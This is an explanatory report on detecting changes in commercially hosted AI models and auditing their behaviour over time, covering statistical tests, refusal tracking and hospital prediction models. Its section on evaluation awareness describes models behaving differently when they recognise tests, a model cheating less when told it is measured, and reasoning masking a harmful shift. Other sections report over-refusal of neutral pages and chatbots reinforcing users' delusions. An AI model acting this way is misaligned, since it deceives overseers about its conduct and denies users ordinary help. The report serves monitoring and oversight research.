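The calculations for rare failures assume that a system stays the same while the evidence builds up. Someone who uses a model through a company's servers can't check this directly. The advice charity's supplier could train the model further, or replace it with a cheaper copy, and keep the old name. To detect a change, the charity would have to rely on the model's answers, or on the numbers that some services send with them.

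### Why identical questions get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw:

P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" 30% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 84% and 16%. At temperatures near zero, the token with the highest score is almost always chosen.

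A temperature of zero removes the deliberate randomness, but some variation remains. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the scores. Two requests a minute apart may also run on different hardware. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the probabilities in its responses fluctuated around a steady average.

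A search for change therefore has to start with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged system. Suppose 24 of the charity's 400 fixed questions have different outcomes after an update, enough to delay it under the protocol. Before blaming the update, the charity should run all 400 questions twice on the old version. If only two outcomes differ between those runs, the update almost certainly changed something. If 16 differ, ordinary variation accounts for most of the 24, and the other eight could easily be chance.

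### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this idea into a formal test. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the service and from a trusted reference. If the company has published the model's weights, the reference can be a copy that the tester runs. For a closed model, the reference has to be the service's own earlier answers. The test then checks whether answers from the two sources are as similar to each other as answers from a single source are.

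Gao and colleagues measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where both have the same token. To compare two samples of answers, they add the average number of matches within each sample and subtract twice the average number between the samples. If 50-token answers match at 12 positions on average within each sample and at 9 between them, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For two samples from the same model, it would be close to zero.

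With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would produce only one or two such results. Some of the eleven differed more from the original than a different model would have.

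Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, and found that what one reseller sold as GPT-5 differed from the official version on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, a pass doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A reseller could pass on mathematics and still supply a different model for medical questions.

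Each of Gao and colleagues' audits cost less than $1, but the cost adds up if someone repeats the audit every hour. Standard ability tests also become expensive when repeated often. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project called DailyBench that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method. Some services report each token along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely alternatives (−0.69 for a probability of 50%, −3.0 for 5%). The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output. Further training or quantisation usually alters nearly all of a model's weights, so it tends to affect even the response to a meaningless prompt.

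The tester repeats the request several times on each of two dates and averages each token's log-probability. Services report only the top five to 20 tokens, so a token that is missing from one response gets the lowest value in that response. The distance between the two dates is the average absolute difference:

S = (1/n) · Σ |a_i − b_i|

n is the number of different tokens that appeared, and a_i and b_i are the average log-probabilities of token i on the first and second dates. If the averages for three tokens change from −0.7, −1.6 and −2.3 to −0.9, −1.5 and −2.0, they differ by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so S is 0.2.

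Because of the fluctuations, S is above zero even for an unchanged model. A permutation test shows how large it gets by chance. With ten responses from each date, a computer pools all 20, randomly splits them into two groups of ten, and recalculates S, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If nothing had changed, the dates would be arbitrary labels and the real S would be similar to the shuffled values. If the real S is 0.2 and only eight of the 1,000 shuffles give a value at least that large, the p-value is 0.008, and the tester concludes that something has changed.

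Chauvin and colleagues tested the method's sensitivity on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models, which they made by training the models a little further, deleting some weights or adding noise. They scored how well each method separated altered models from unaltered ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions 0.878, and model equality testing 0.670. The margins of error for tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so tracking may not be better at detecting changes overall, but it is much cheaper. At GPT-4.1's rates, checking one endpoint every hour for a year costs about $0.14 with tracking, $146 with model equality testing and $332 with the algebra questions.

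### What hourly tracking found in 2025

The low price allowed Chauvin and colleagues to check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers. Two of the 37 were probably duplicates, since they appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same model.

The team used a much stricter rule than the usual 5% test, because the study covered 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly checks, and a 5% test would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms even if no model had changed. The team compared each run of 24 hourly readings with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities had typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. Under this rule, the field study would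 have missed many of the small changes that the method caught in the laboratory.

The rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, but it varied widely between providers. Fireworks, which serves open models, had nine in 4.1 endpoint-years, while OpenAI had none in 6.9. By the rule of three, OpenAI's true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 a year, or higher if its endpoints tend to change together. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights. Publishing a model's weights does not oblige the companies that serve it to use them unaltered, though users might expect these models to be the most stable.

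No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four of them about changes they had suspected in earlier data. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A jump as large as 12 standard deviations is good evidence that something changed, but the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, so there is almost no evidence about what changed.

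The method also cannot show whether a change matters to users. In one of the 37 cases, the output tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers think was a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens. A benefits claimant would probably not have noticed. The method would also miss a provider making answers much shorter at busy times if the first token was unaffected. When the method detects a change, the charity could run its 400 fixed questions and review extra answers, but a year with no detected changes would not show that the advice was still good.

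### Services that report no probabilities

Most services don't provide log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues reached 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 164 returned log-probabilities. A provider can also obstruct the method. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter. A provider could conceal changes by always returning a stored response to the letter "x", though customers might notice inconsistencies elsewhere.

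*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only the model's output. It relies on "border inputs", which are prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. If an update raises the score of one of these tokens by 0.01, its probability at temperature 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to over 99.99%, so a prompt that used to produce two different tokens now almost always produces the same one.

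To find border inputs, the tester sends random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those whose outputs differ. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services the researchers tried. They tested the method on 131 endpoints and estimated that it costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that needs only output. But each service needs its own search. The method in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using the same fixed set of ordinary prompts for every service, even after a service changes.

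Some changes affect only a fraction of requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. If such a fault affected requests at random, a tester who sent one request an hour would have encountered it about four times a day, and averaging the day's results would have reduced its measured effect to about a sixth of its actual size.

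### Measuring a change in conduct

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, examined whether a model had become more willing to do harmful things, and how small a shift a test could reliably detect. He borrowed the method laboratories use to check scales, in which they weigh the same object twice, weigh some objects of known weight, and state the precision.

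The test's basic unit is the stem, a question about one kind of conduct, such as whether the model would accept being shut down by its operator. Another model rewrites each stem in six ways. Thirty stems cover self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task needs, and another 30 cover acceptance of oversight. The test also includes 35 single requests for help with something harmful. A separate language model sorts the replies, and the score is the percentage that are acceptable.

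Replies to paraphrases of the same stem are correlated, so 180 replies in Kaplan's data could provide as little information as 60 independent ones. He therefore calculates the margins of error by resampling whole stems.

For the null test, every version of a model answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about three percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. Few earlier studies included a comparable test. The closest, according to Kaplan, is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of ChatGPT versions, which reported that the same version gave different answers when asked the same question again 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

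Kaplan trained models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers in each training set with subtly harmful ones. He compared each model with a version trained only on correct answers, because extra training can change a model's behavior even if the material is harmless. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, training on correct answers alone lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points. If he had compared the models trained on harmful answers with the original model, he would have wrongly attributed some of this drop to the harmful answers.

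He then divided the noise by source. The model that sorted the replies accounted for only 2% to 16% of it, and the tested models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. Adding stems would therefore improve precision much more than using a better sorting model. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many stems. With 30 stems, the smallest shift in self-interest that the test could reliably detect was about three points in the steadiest model and 6.5 to 11 points in the others.

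When Kaplan finds no change, he reports how large a change the test could have missed. For example, he can say that one model's self-interest score was within three points of the comparison model's, which is more useful than saying there was "no significant difference". The charity could report its six-monthly comparison of languages in the same way. It could also use known doses harmlessly, by giving a test copy of the assistant last year's benefit rates for 5% or 10% of questions and checking whether reviewers notice.

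### The shift that reasoning concealed

Kaplan's other model, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. The table shows how many percentage points each model's self-interest score moved compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
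| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the training answers were harmful, but with reasoning off it had shifted by 30 points at 75%. The 4.7-point drop at 25% is too small for the test to distinguish from noise. Measurements of the model's internal state also changed steadily as the harmful share rose. When Kaplan limited the reasoning to 256 tokens, the shift at 75% fell from about 21 points to 5, so even short, unfinished reasoning hid most of the shift.

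Kaplan found unacceptable reasoning followed by an acceptable answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so Qwen does not seem to have been planning something harmful and then giving an innocent answer. The 30-point gap may exist because the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it replies immediately. Or reasoning may give the model's original safety training more influence. A ceiling effect may explain part of the gap, since the comparison model already gave acceptable answers 97% of the time with reasoning on, but it can't explain all 30 points.

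This matters for a long-term study because operators change reasoning settings to save time and money. One of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 lowered its default amount of reasoning. If a supplier retrained the charity's model in March and shortened its reasoning in September, harmful conduct caused by the retraining could first appear in September, and the charity would wrongly blame the shorter reasoning. Running the fixed questions with reasoning both on and off would reveal the shift in March, if the supplier allows both settings.

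Kaplan's results come from two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. He caused every shift deliberately and did not test any provider's update. For most doses, he did only one training run. To check the automated judge, Kaplan labelled only 20 replies himself, and an AI assistant labelled 60. The central finding is still hard to dismiss, because a 30-point difference between two settings of the same model is far larger than the error from any of these sources. It is unknown whether reasoning conceals as much in larger models.

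The unmodified Qwen's scores differed by up to about three points between servers, as much as the smallest shift the test could detect. Kaplan advises running all versions on the same server, but outsiders testing a commercial service can't arrange that. They can instead repeat the null test on several days, so that the measured noise includes differences between servers. The judge also has to stay the same, because its errors cancel out only if it makes the same ones before and after a change. A study that uses a hosted model as judge should therefore store all the replies and be ready to score them again.

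### When a model recognises the test

Models increasingly detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when tested could pass the same set of questions every month for years while its behaviour in real use got worse.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers this part of a wider trend. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

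A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% does not show how wrong the results are. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring an effect. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

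Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may therefore affect its results more than whether it recognises that it is being tested.

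The worst case for a long-term study is a model whose sensitivity to testing changes between versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment which suggests that this has happened. The task tempted the model to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% and 7%. Between the two versions, cheating therefore fell by 23 percentage points without the line but by 46 with it. A team that ran only one form of the test would not have known that the result depended on the wording. The exact figures may not hold up, because the experiment took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single task.

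Kaplan looked for the same problem in his own study. Two AI judges rated his questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test, but answers to the most test-like questions shifted no more or less than answers to the others. This offers some reassurance about models that changed as a side effect of training. Kaplan did not test a model that conceals its conduct on purpose, so the result reveals little about that case.

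Log-probability tracking largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests, because one letter of input and one token of output leave a model no room to reason about whether it is being tested. For conduct, the charity can make its tests harder to recognise by using real questions from claimants, with personal details removed, and replacing some of them each month. The 600 live answers that its reviewers score also provide a partial check. If the assistant improves on the fixed questions but not in live use, the charity should trust the live results.

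## What repeated outside tests of the same AI services have found

Outside researchers have found AI services changing in ways that mattered to users, sometimes for the better. But most of their studies lasted less than four months, and several included only two measurements. It is doubtful whether some of the changes were larger than chance variation, and the cause of a change is often unknown.

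### Audits that led to repairs

The best-known repeated audit concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, found that two standard collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people (79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other), so a product could score well on average while making many errors on everybody else. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on a more balanced collection, which they assembled from portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The highest error rate for any product was 34.7% on darker-skinned women and 0.8% on lighter-skinned men.

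*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, about 15 months after the original measurements. By then all three companies had released new versions. Their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. The second test also included Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

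This is fairly good evidence that public criticism led the named companies to fix their products. But Amazon and Kairos had no earlier scores, so the comparison shows that they were behind in 2018 but not whether they had improved. The named companies also knew which test they had done badly on, so they may have improved more on portraits of politicians than on other photographs.

Publicizing a problem does not always lead a company to fix it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, note that investigations of housing advertisements on Facebook kept finding breaches of anti-discrimination law.

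### Whether GPT-4 got worse in 2023

In 2023 many users complained that ChatGPT was getting worse. OpenAI offered dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June of that year, so Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, could test both versions of each model on the same questions, covering eight kinds of task. The result that drew most attention was on judging whether a number was prime. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

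Those figures come from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. In the original test every number was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reported that when they also tested composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the original paper showed a loss of capability. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* distinguishes capability, which is what a model can do given the right prompt, from behaviour, which is how it responds to a particular prompt.

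The revised test supports the critics' view of GPT-4's June version but not of its March version. The June version labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite. The March version classified most of the primes and most of the composites correctly, so it was doing more than guessing.

The two versions differed mainly in whether they showed their working. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version's answers averaged four characters, the length of "[No]", compared with 638 for the March version. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou left out the request for reasoning, the March version scored only 59.6%. Skipping the steps could explain about 24 of the 33 points GPT-4 lost, and a differently worded prompt might have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

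Formatting caused a similar problem with computer code. The June versions put extra marks around their code, so it failed a test that ran each answer unedited. A person could easily have deleted the marks, but software that passes the code straight to another program would have stopped working. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist who had used GPT to build data interfaces, describes how a whole application can malfunction when its underlying model changes without notice.

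The comparison is strong evidence that a service can change a great deal in three months, but weak evidence that GPT-4 became less able. It is also a poor measure of how much a typical answer changed, because Chen, Zaharia and Zou set out to show that large changes occur on simple tasks, not to survey everything ChatGPT does. They mention another project, ChatLog, that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found mostly small shifts, under 5%, on common tests.

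### Sudden steps and their causes

Testing a service only twice cannot show whether it changed gradually or overnight. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues questioned 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the election and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front, for a total of over 12,000 prompts.

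The design has two controls. Eight of the 12 models had no internet access, so the day's news could not have altered their answers. Also, 158 of the questions were about things that should not change during a campaign, such as how the election works. To compare long written answers, the researchers converted each one into a list of 384 numbers that roughly represents its meaning. They measured how far each day's answer was from the average answer to the same question. A lasting jump in that distance suggests that something changed on the day the jump began.

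The researchers found three such steps in the models without internet access, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October step has a known cause. The researchers accessed GPT-4o through OpenAI's general name for it, and between 2 and 3 October OpenAI switched that name from the model's May version to its August version. The step appeared only in GPT-4o, which is good evidence that the method can detect a real update.

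The September steps are harder to explain. The one on 3 September affected several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, competitors that are very unlikely to have coordinated an update. The researchers had also requested fixed, dated versions of at least two of the Claude models. That same day, they switched to a different version of a Perplexity model. An accidental change in their own software therefore seems at least as likely as a change by the providers, although the data don't prove it.

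The changes were small. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to forecast the vote by saying that accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards, its refusals began with an apology. On 23 September it predicted that more voters would view Kamala Harris unfavourably than favourably, and commented on her "net unfavorable rating". A day later, its comment referred instead to the challenges she faced in public perception. Few readers would notice such a difference in one answer, but Cen and colleagues found similar differences across many questions.

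Some of the variation was noise or came from the study itself. Answers fluctuated from day to day even at temperature zero, most of all in Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers could not identify the cause, though batching customers' requests together is a plausible one. To save money, they cut off every answer after 128 tokens. Models with a search tool often used those tokens to restate the question, so their recorded answers looked more alike than the full answers would have. In mid-October, GPT-4o with search began giving more incomplete answers, which probably caused an abrupt change in its results unrelated to the election.

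Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, report a much larger change in behaviour. They tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusions and conspiracy theories over a long conversation. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who, for instance, believes that overheard conversations are answering his thoughts. After 20 exchanges, the researchers compared harmful behaviour, such as treating the delusion as true, with helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. In early October 2025, they repeated the 14 opening messages that the SpiralBench benchmark had used in mid-August, shortly after the release of GPT-5.

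In August, harmful behaviour from ChatGPT-5 outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o faced the same simulated user and grading, and its results barely changed, so neither is likely to have caused the reversal.

Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but such a large reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Its exact size is less certain because the comparison uses only an AI model's grades. Two people also graded the October conversations, and in their average scores helpful behaviour was about 2.6 times harmful behaviour, rather than ten times.

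The cause could be any update OpenAI made in those weeks, because the researchers reached ChatGPT-5 through a model name that, according to OpenAI's documentation, always points to the version currently used in ChatGPT. The reversal was an improvement, and the researchers found it by repeating the test. They therefore overstate the problem when they argue that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a product can change this much under the same name. Their result is a reason to date every test and repeat it.

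It is also unclear whether people using the ChatGPT app saw the same improvement, because nobody ran the August test in the app. In October, ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour scored 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in the app, where the model suggested outside help about 40 times as often.

Some researchers compare successive editions of a model instead of following one service. Kaplan cites M. Z. Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026), which examined changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. *The Moving Target* reports results from five trust-related tests on three generations each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Scores changed between neighbouring generations by much more than chance would produce if each answer were independent.

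These studies can help a hospital or charity decide whether to upgrade, since they show that an old version's safety scores may not apply to the new one. They cannot show whether a version changed while people were using it. Kaplan also points out that neither Naser nor the other researchers who have tracked model behaviour from outside state the smallest change their tests could detect.

### Refusals that seemed to follow the news

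Dai and colleagues built a system called AI Watchman to track which subjects language models refuse to discuss. They chose 421 social topics, mostly from those studied by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about them. Every two weeks the system prompts each model to repeat every page. It also runs the pages weekly through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter for harmful text. Because Wikipedia pages are mostly neutral in tone and the text never changes, a new refusal should reflect a change in the model or its safeguards.

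Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, in line with OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 would refuse less. The real difference may be smaller, because the system recognises refusals from a list of phrases and does not count evasions, such as offering a "neutral" summary or stopping partway through. These evasions are becoming more common. Many of the refusals counted for GPT-4.1 were also not obviously political, since the model cited the length of the text in 69.8% of them. However, it repeated hundreds of longer pages, so length may not have been the true reason.

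Two increases in refusals coincided with political news. Between 18 August and 1 September, during negotiations over a ceasefire in Gaza, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, as Texas legislators debated and passed a bill against abortion medication, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% a week later.

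These percentages are based on very few pages. The 20% for abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The Israel topic probably has about ten pages, so refusals would have risen from two to six. If four pages changed at random, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight, and AI Watchman was following 421 topics, so chance alone could produce such a shift in some of them. GPT-4.1 was also the least consistent of the models, refusing 173 pages on some dates and repeating them on others. GPT-5's refusals on Israel did not increase. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may apply policy changes to one model at a time, but chance variation in one inconsistent model would look much the same.

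The evidence on abortion is better because the researchers repeated some requests 100 times. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page. AI Watchman had recorded "Anti-abortion movements" as a page the model would repeat, but the model refused it 75 times, so making only one request per page can evidently give the wrong impression.

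The researchers made these repeated requests only after the increase, so they have no equally precise baseline. Even so, a model that refused "Abortion" 88% of the time would have only about a 1-in-70 chance of not refusing it in two consecutive earlier rounds. The increase in GPT-4.1's refusals was therefore probably real, as Dai and colleagues conclude. The evidence for a real increase in GPT-5's refusals is weaker, because it involves two pages and the refusals soon stopped.

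Neither increase can be tied to politics with any confidence. Abortion and Israel are in the news most weeks, so a researcher who sees a jump and looks for a matching event will usually find one. A fairer test would be to choose the topics and dates in advance, such as scheduled votes on abortion laws, and then check whether refusals rise more on those topics than on others.

### The case for permanent monitoring

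Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that one-off audits and occasional follow-ups are not enough. They call for systems that query many models daily or weekly, indefinitely, much as governments collect employment data. They note that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election, and that 39% of Americans in a 2026 poll had at least rarely used AI to understand politics. Metaxa is one of the researchers behind AI Watchman.

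Their argument rests on four features of chatbots: they are dynamic (they keep changing), ephemeral (answers disappear), embedded (filters and other software affect the output) and personalised (answers may depend on what the system remembers about the user). The point about disappearing answers is the most persuasive, because once a company withdraws a version, nobody can find out what it would have told voters last August unless somebody asked at the time and kept the answer.

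Filters and personalisation are a stronger reason to test realistically than to test often. Weekly API tests would have missed the decline of Claude Code, and they also miss any effect of stored memories. Cen and colleagues would have liked to test the chatbot apps directly, but at the time the apps limited the number of questions, and avoiding personalisation would have meant opening new accounts every day.

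Some of the reported changes are plainly larger than noise. On a second arithmetic task in the 2023 comparison, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers differed between March and June, while an unchanged version gave different answers to repeated questions at most 7.0% of the time. The repairs to face analysis and the reversal in ChatGPT-5 are also too large to dismiss as noise, but the increase in refusals about Israel could be due to chance.

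Researchers know which update caused a change mainly when the company had published a new version or a dated name, as with the face-analysis products, GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in October 2024. They have not established what caused the steps of September 2024, the abortion refusals or the ChatGPT-5 reversal. More frequent tests would date such changes more precisely, but researchers would still need the company's records to find out what it altered and why. Metaxa and Engler accept that their examples do not prove a causal link. Permanent monitoring is therefore well justified for keeping a public record, but much less so for uncovering companies' political motives.

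It would also cost more than the existing projects suggest. Cen and colleagues spent $33,482 on 16 weeks of questions, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman weekly on three models, with one request per page, would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, which would raise that annual cost to between about $170,000 and $360,000. Even with 20 repetitions, the estimated refusal rate for a borderline page would be accurate only to within about 22 percentage points.

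A plan requiring fewer requests would be to request every page once, as now, and repeat a small fixed set of sensitive pages many times in every round. The researchers would then have a reliable baseline for judging any later rise in refusals on each of those pages.

The studies in the table cover short periods. AI Watchman is meant to run for years, but the results described here cover about three months. Only the face-analysis audits span more than a year, and they consist of two measurements.

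| Study | Time covered | Measurements | Main change | Known cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and Buolamwini | 15 months, 2017 to 2018 | Two | Errors on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points | New versions released after the first audit |
| Cen and colleagues | 16 weeks, 2024 | Almost daily | Three sudden steps, mostly in wording | A GPT-4o update for the October step; none established for the others |
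| Chen, Zaharia and Zou | 3 months, 2023 | Two dated versions | GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1% | New version, which skipped the reasoning steps |
| Dai and colleagues | About 3 months, 2025 | Every two weeks | More refusals on Israel (GPT-4.1) and abortion (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) | None established |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2 months, 2025 | Two | ChatGPT-5 went from mostly harmful to mostly helpful behaviour | None established |
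| Naser | Successive editions of 14 models | Comparison of editions | Moral values changed | New editions |
| *The Moving Target* | Three generations of four model families | Comparison of editions | Scores on trust-related tests changed by more than chance | New editions |

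## Following hospital AI systems when the true outcome arrives later

Outside testers can score most answers immediately, because they already know which numbers are prime and can see when a model refuses. If a hospital model predicts that a patient will die within 90 days, nobody can fully score the prediction until the 90 days are over. But hospitals eventually record what happened to most of their patients, so medicine has some of the longest studies of AI systems. Most of these studies are of prediction models, which use a patient's records or scans to estimate a risk, such as a 15% chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). These models are simpler than chatbots and easier to score. A study of the hospital chatbot would face the same delay, because it can take days to learn whether a patient the chatbot told to wait was having an emergency.

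### Ranking patients and stating their risk

A prediction model can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs.

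Suppose a model gives 100 ward patients a 10% risk of deteriorating and another 100 a 30% risk. In the first year, 10 of the low-risk group and 30 of the high-risk group deteriorate, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Two years later, after improvements in nursing, only 5 and 15 per 100 do. High-risk patients are still three times as likely to deteriorate, and the AUROC falls only from 0.66 to 0.64. But every stated risk is now twice the true one. If a specialist team visits everyone with a stated risk above 20%, it still sees 100 patients but reaches only 15 who will deteriorate, instead of 30.

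Researchers often summarise calibration with a slope and an intercept. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predicted differences between patients are too large. For example, if the slope is 0.7 and the model predicts that one patient's odds are ten times another's, the true odds are only about five times as high. A negative intercept usually means the predicted risks are too high overall.

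### Why a warning can lose value when the model stays the same

Dolin and colleagues distinguish several ways the data can change while the model stays fixed. The inputs can change while their relationship to the outcome stays the same, for example when a hospital starts admitting older patients. That relationship can also change, as when a new drug means that fewer patients with the same blood results die. Or the outcome can become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons.

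A change in how common the outcome is has a large effect on the positive predictive value, which is the share of warnings that come true. It depends on the model's sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom it flags), its specificity (the share of other patients whom it leaves unflagged) and the prevalence of the outcome:

predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

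If 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 80 of them and 90 of the others, so 80 of its 170 warnings are correct, or 47%. If only 50 develop sepsis, the unchanged model flags 40 of them and 95 of the others, and the figure drops to 30%. Nurses then get more than two false alarms for each true one.

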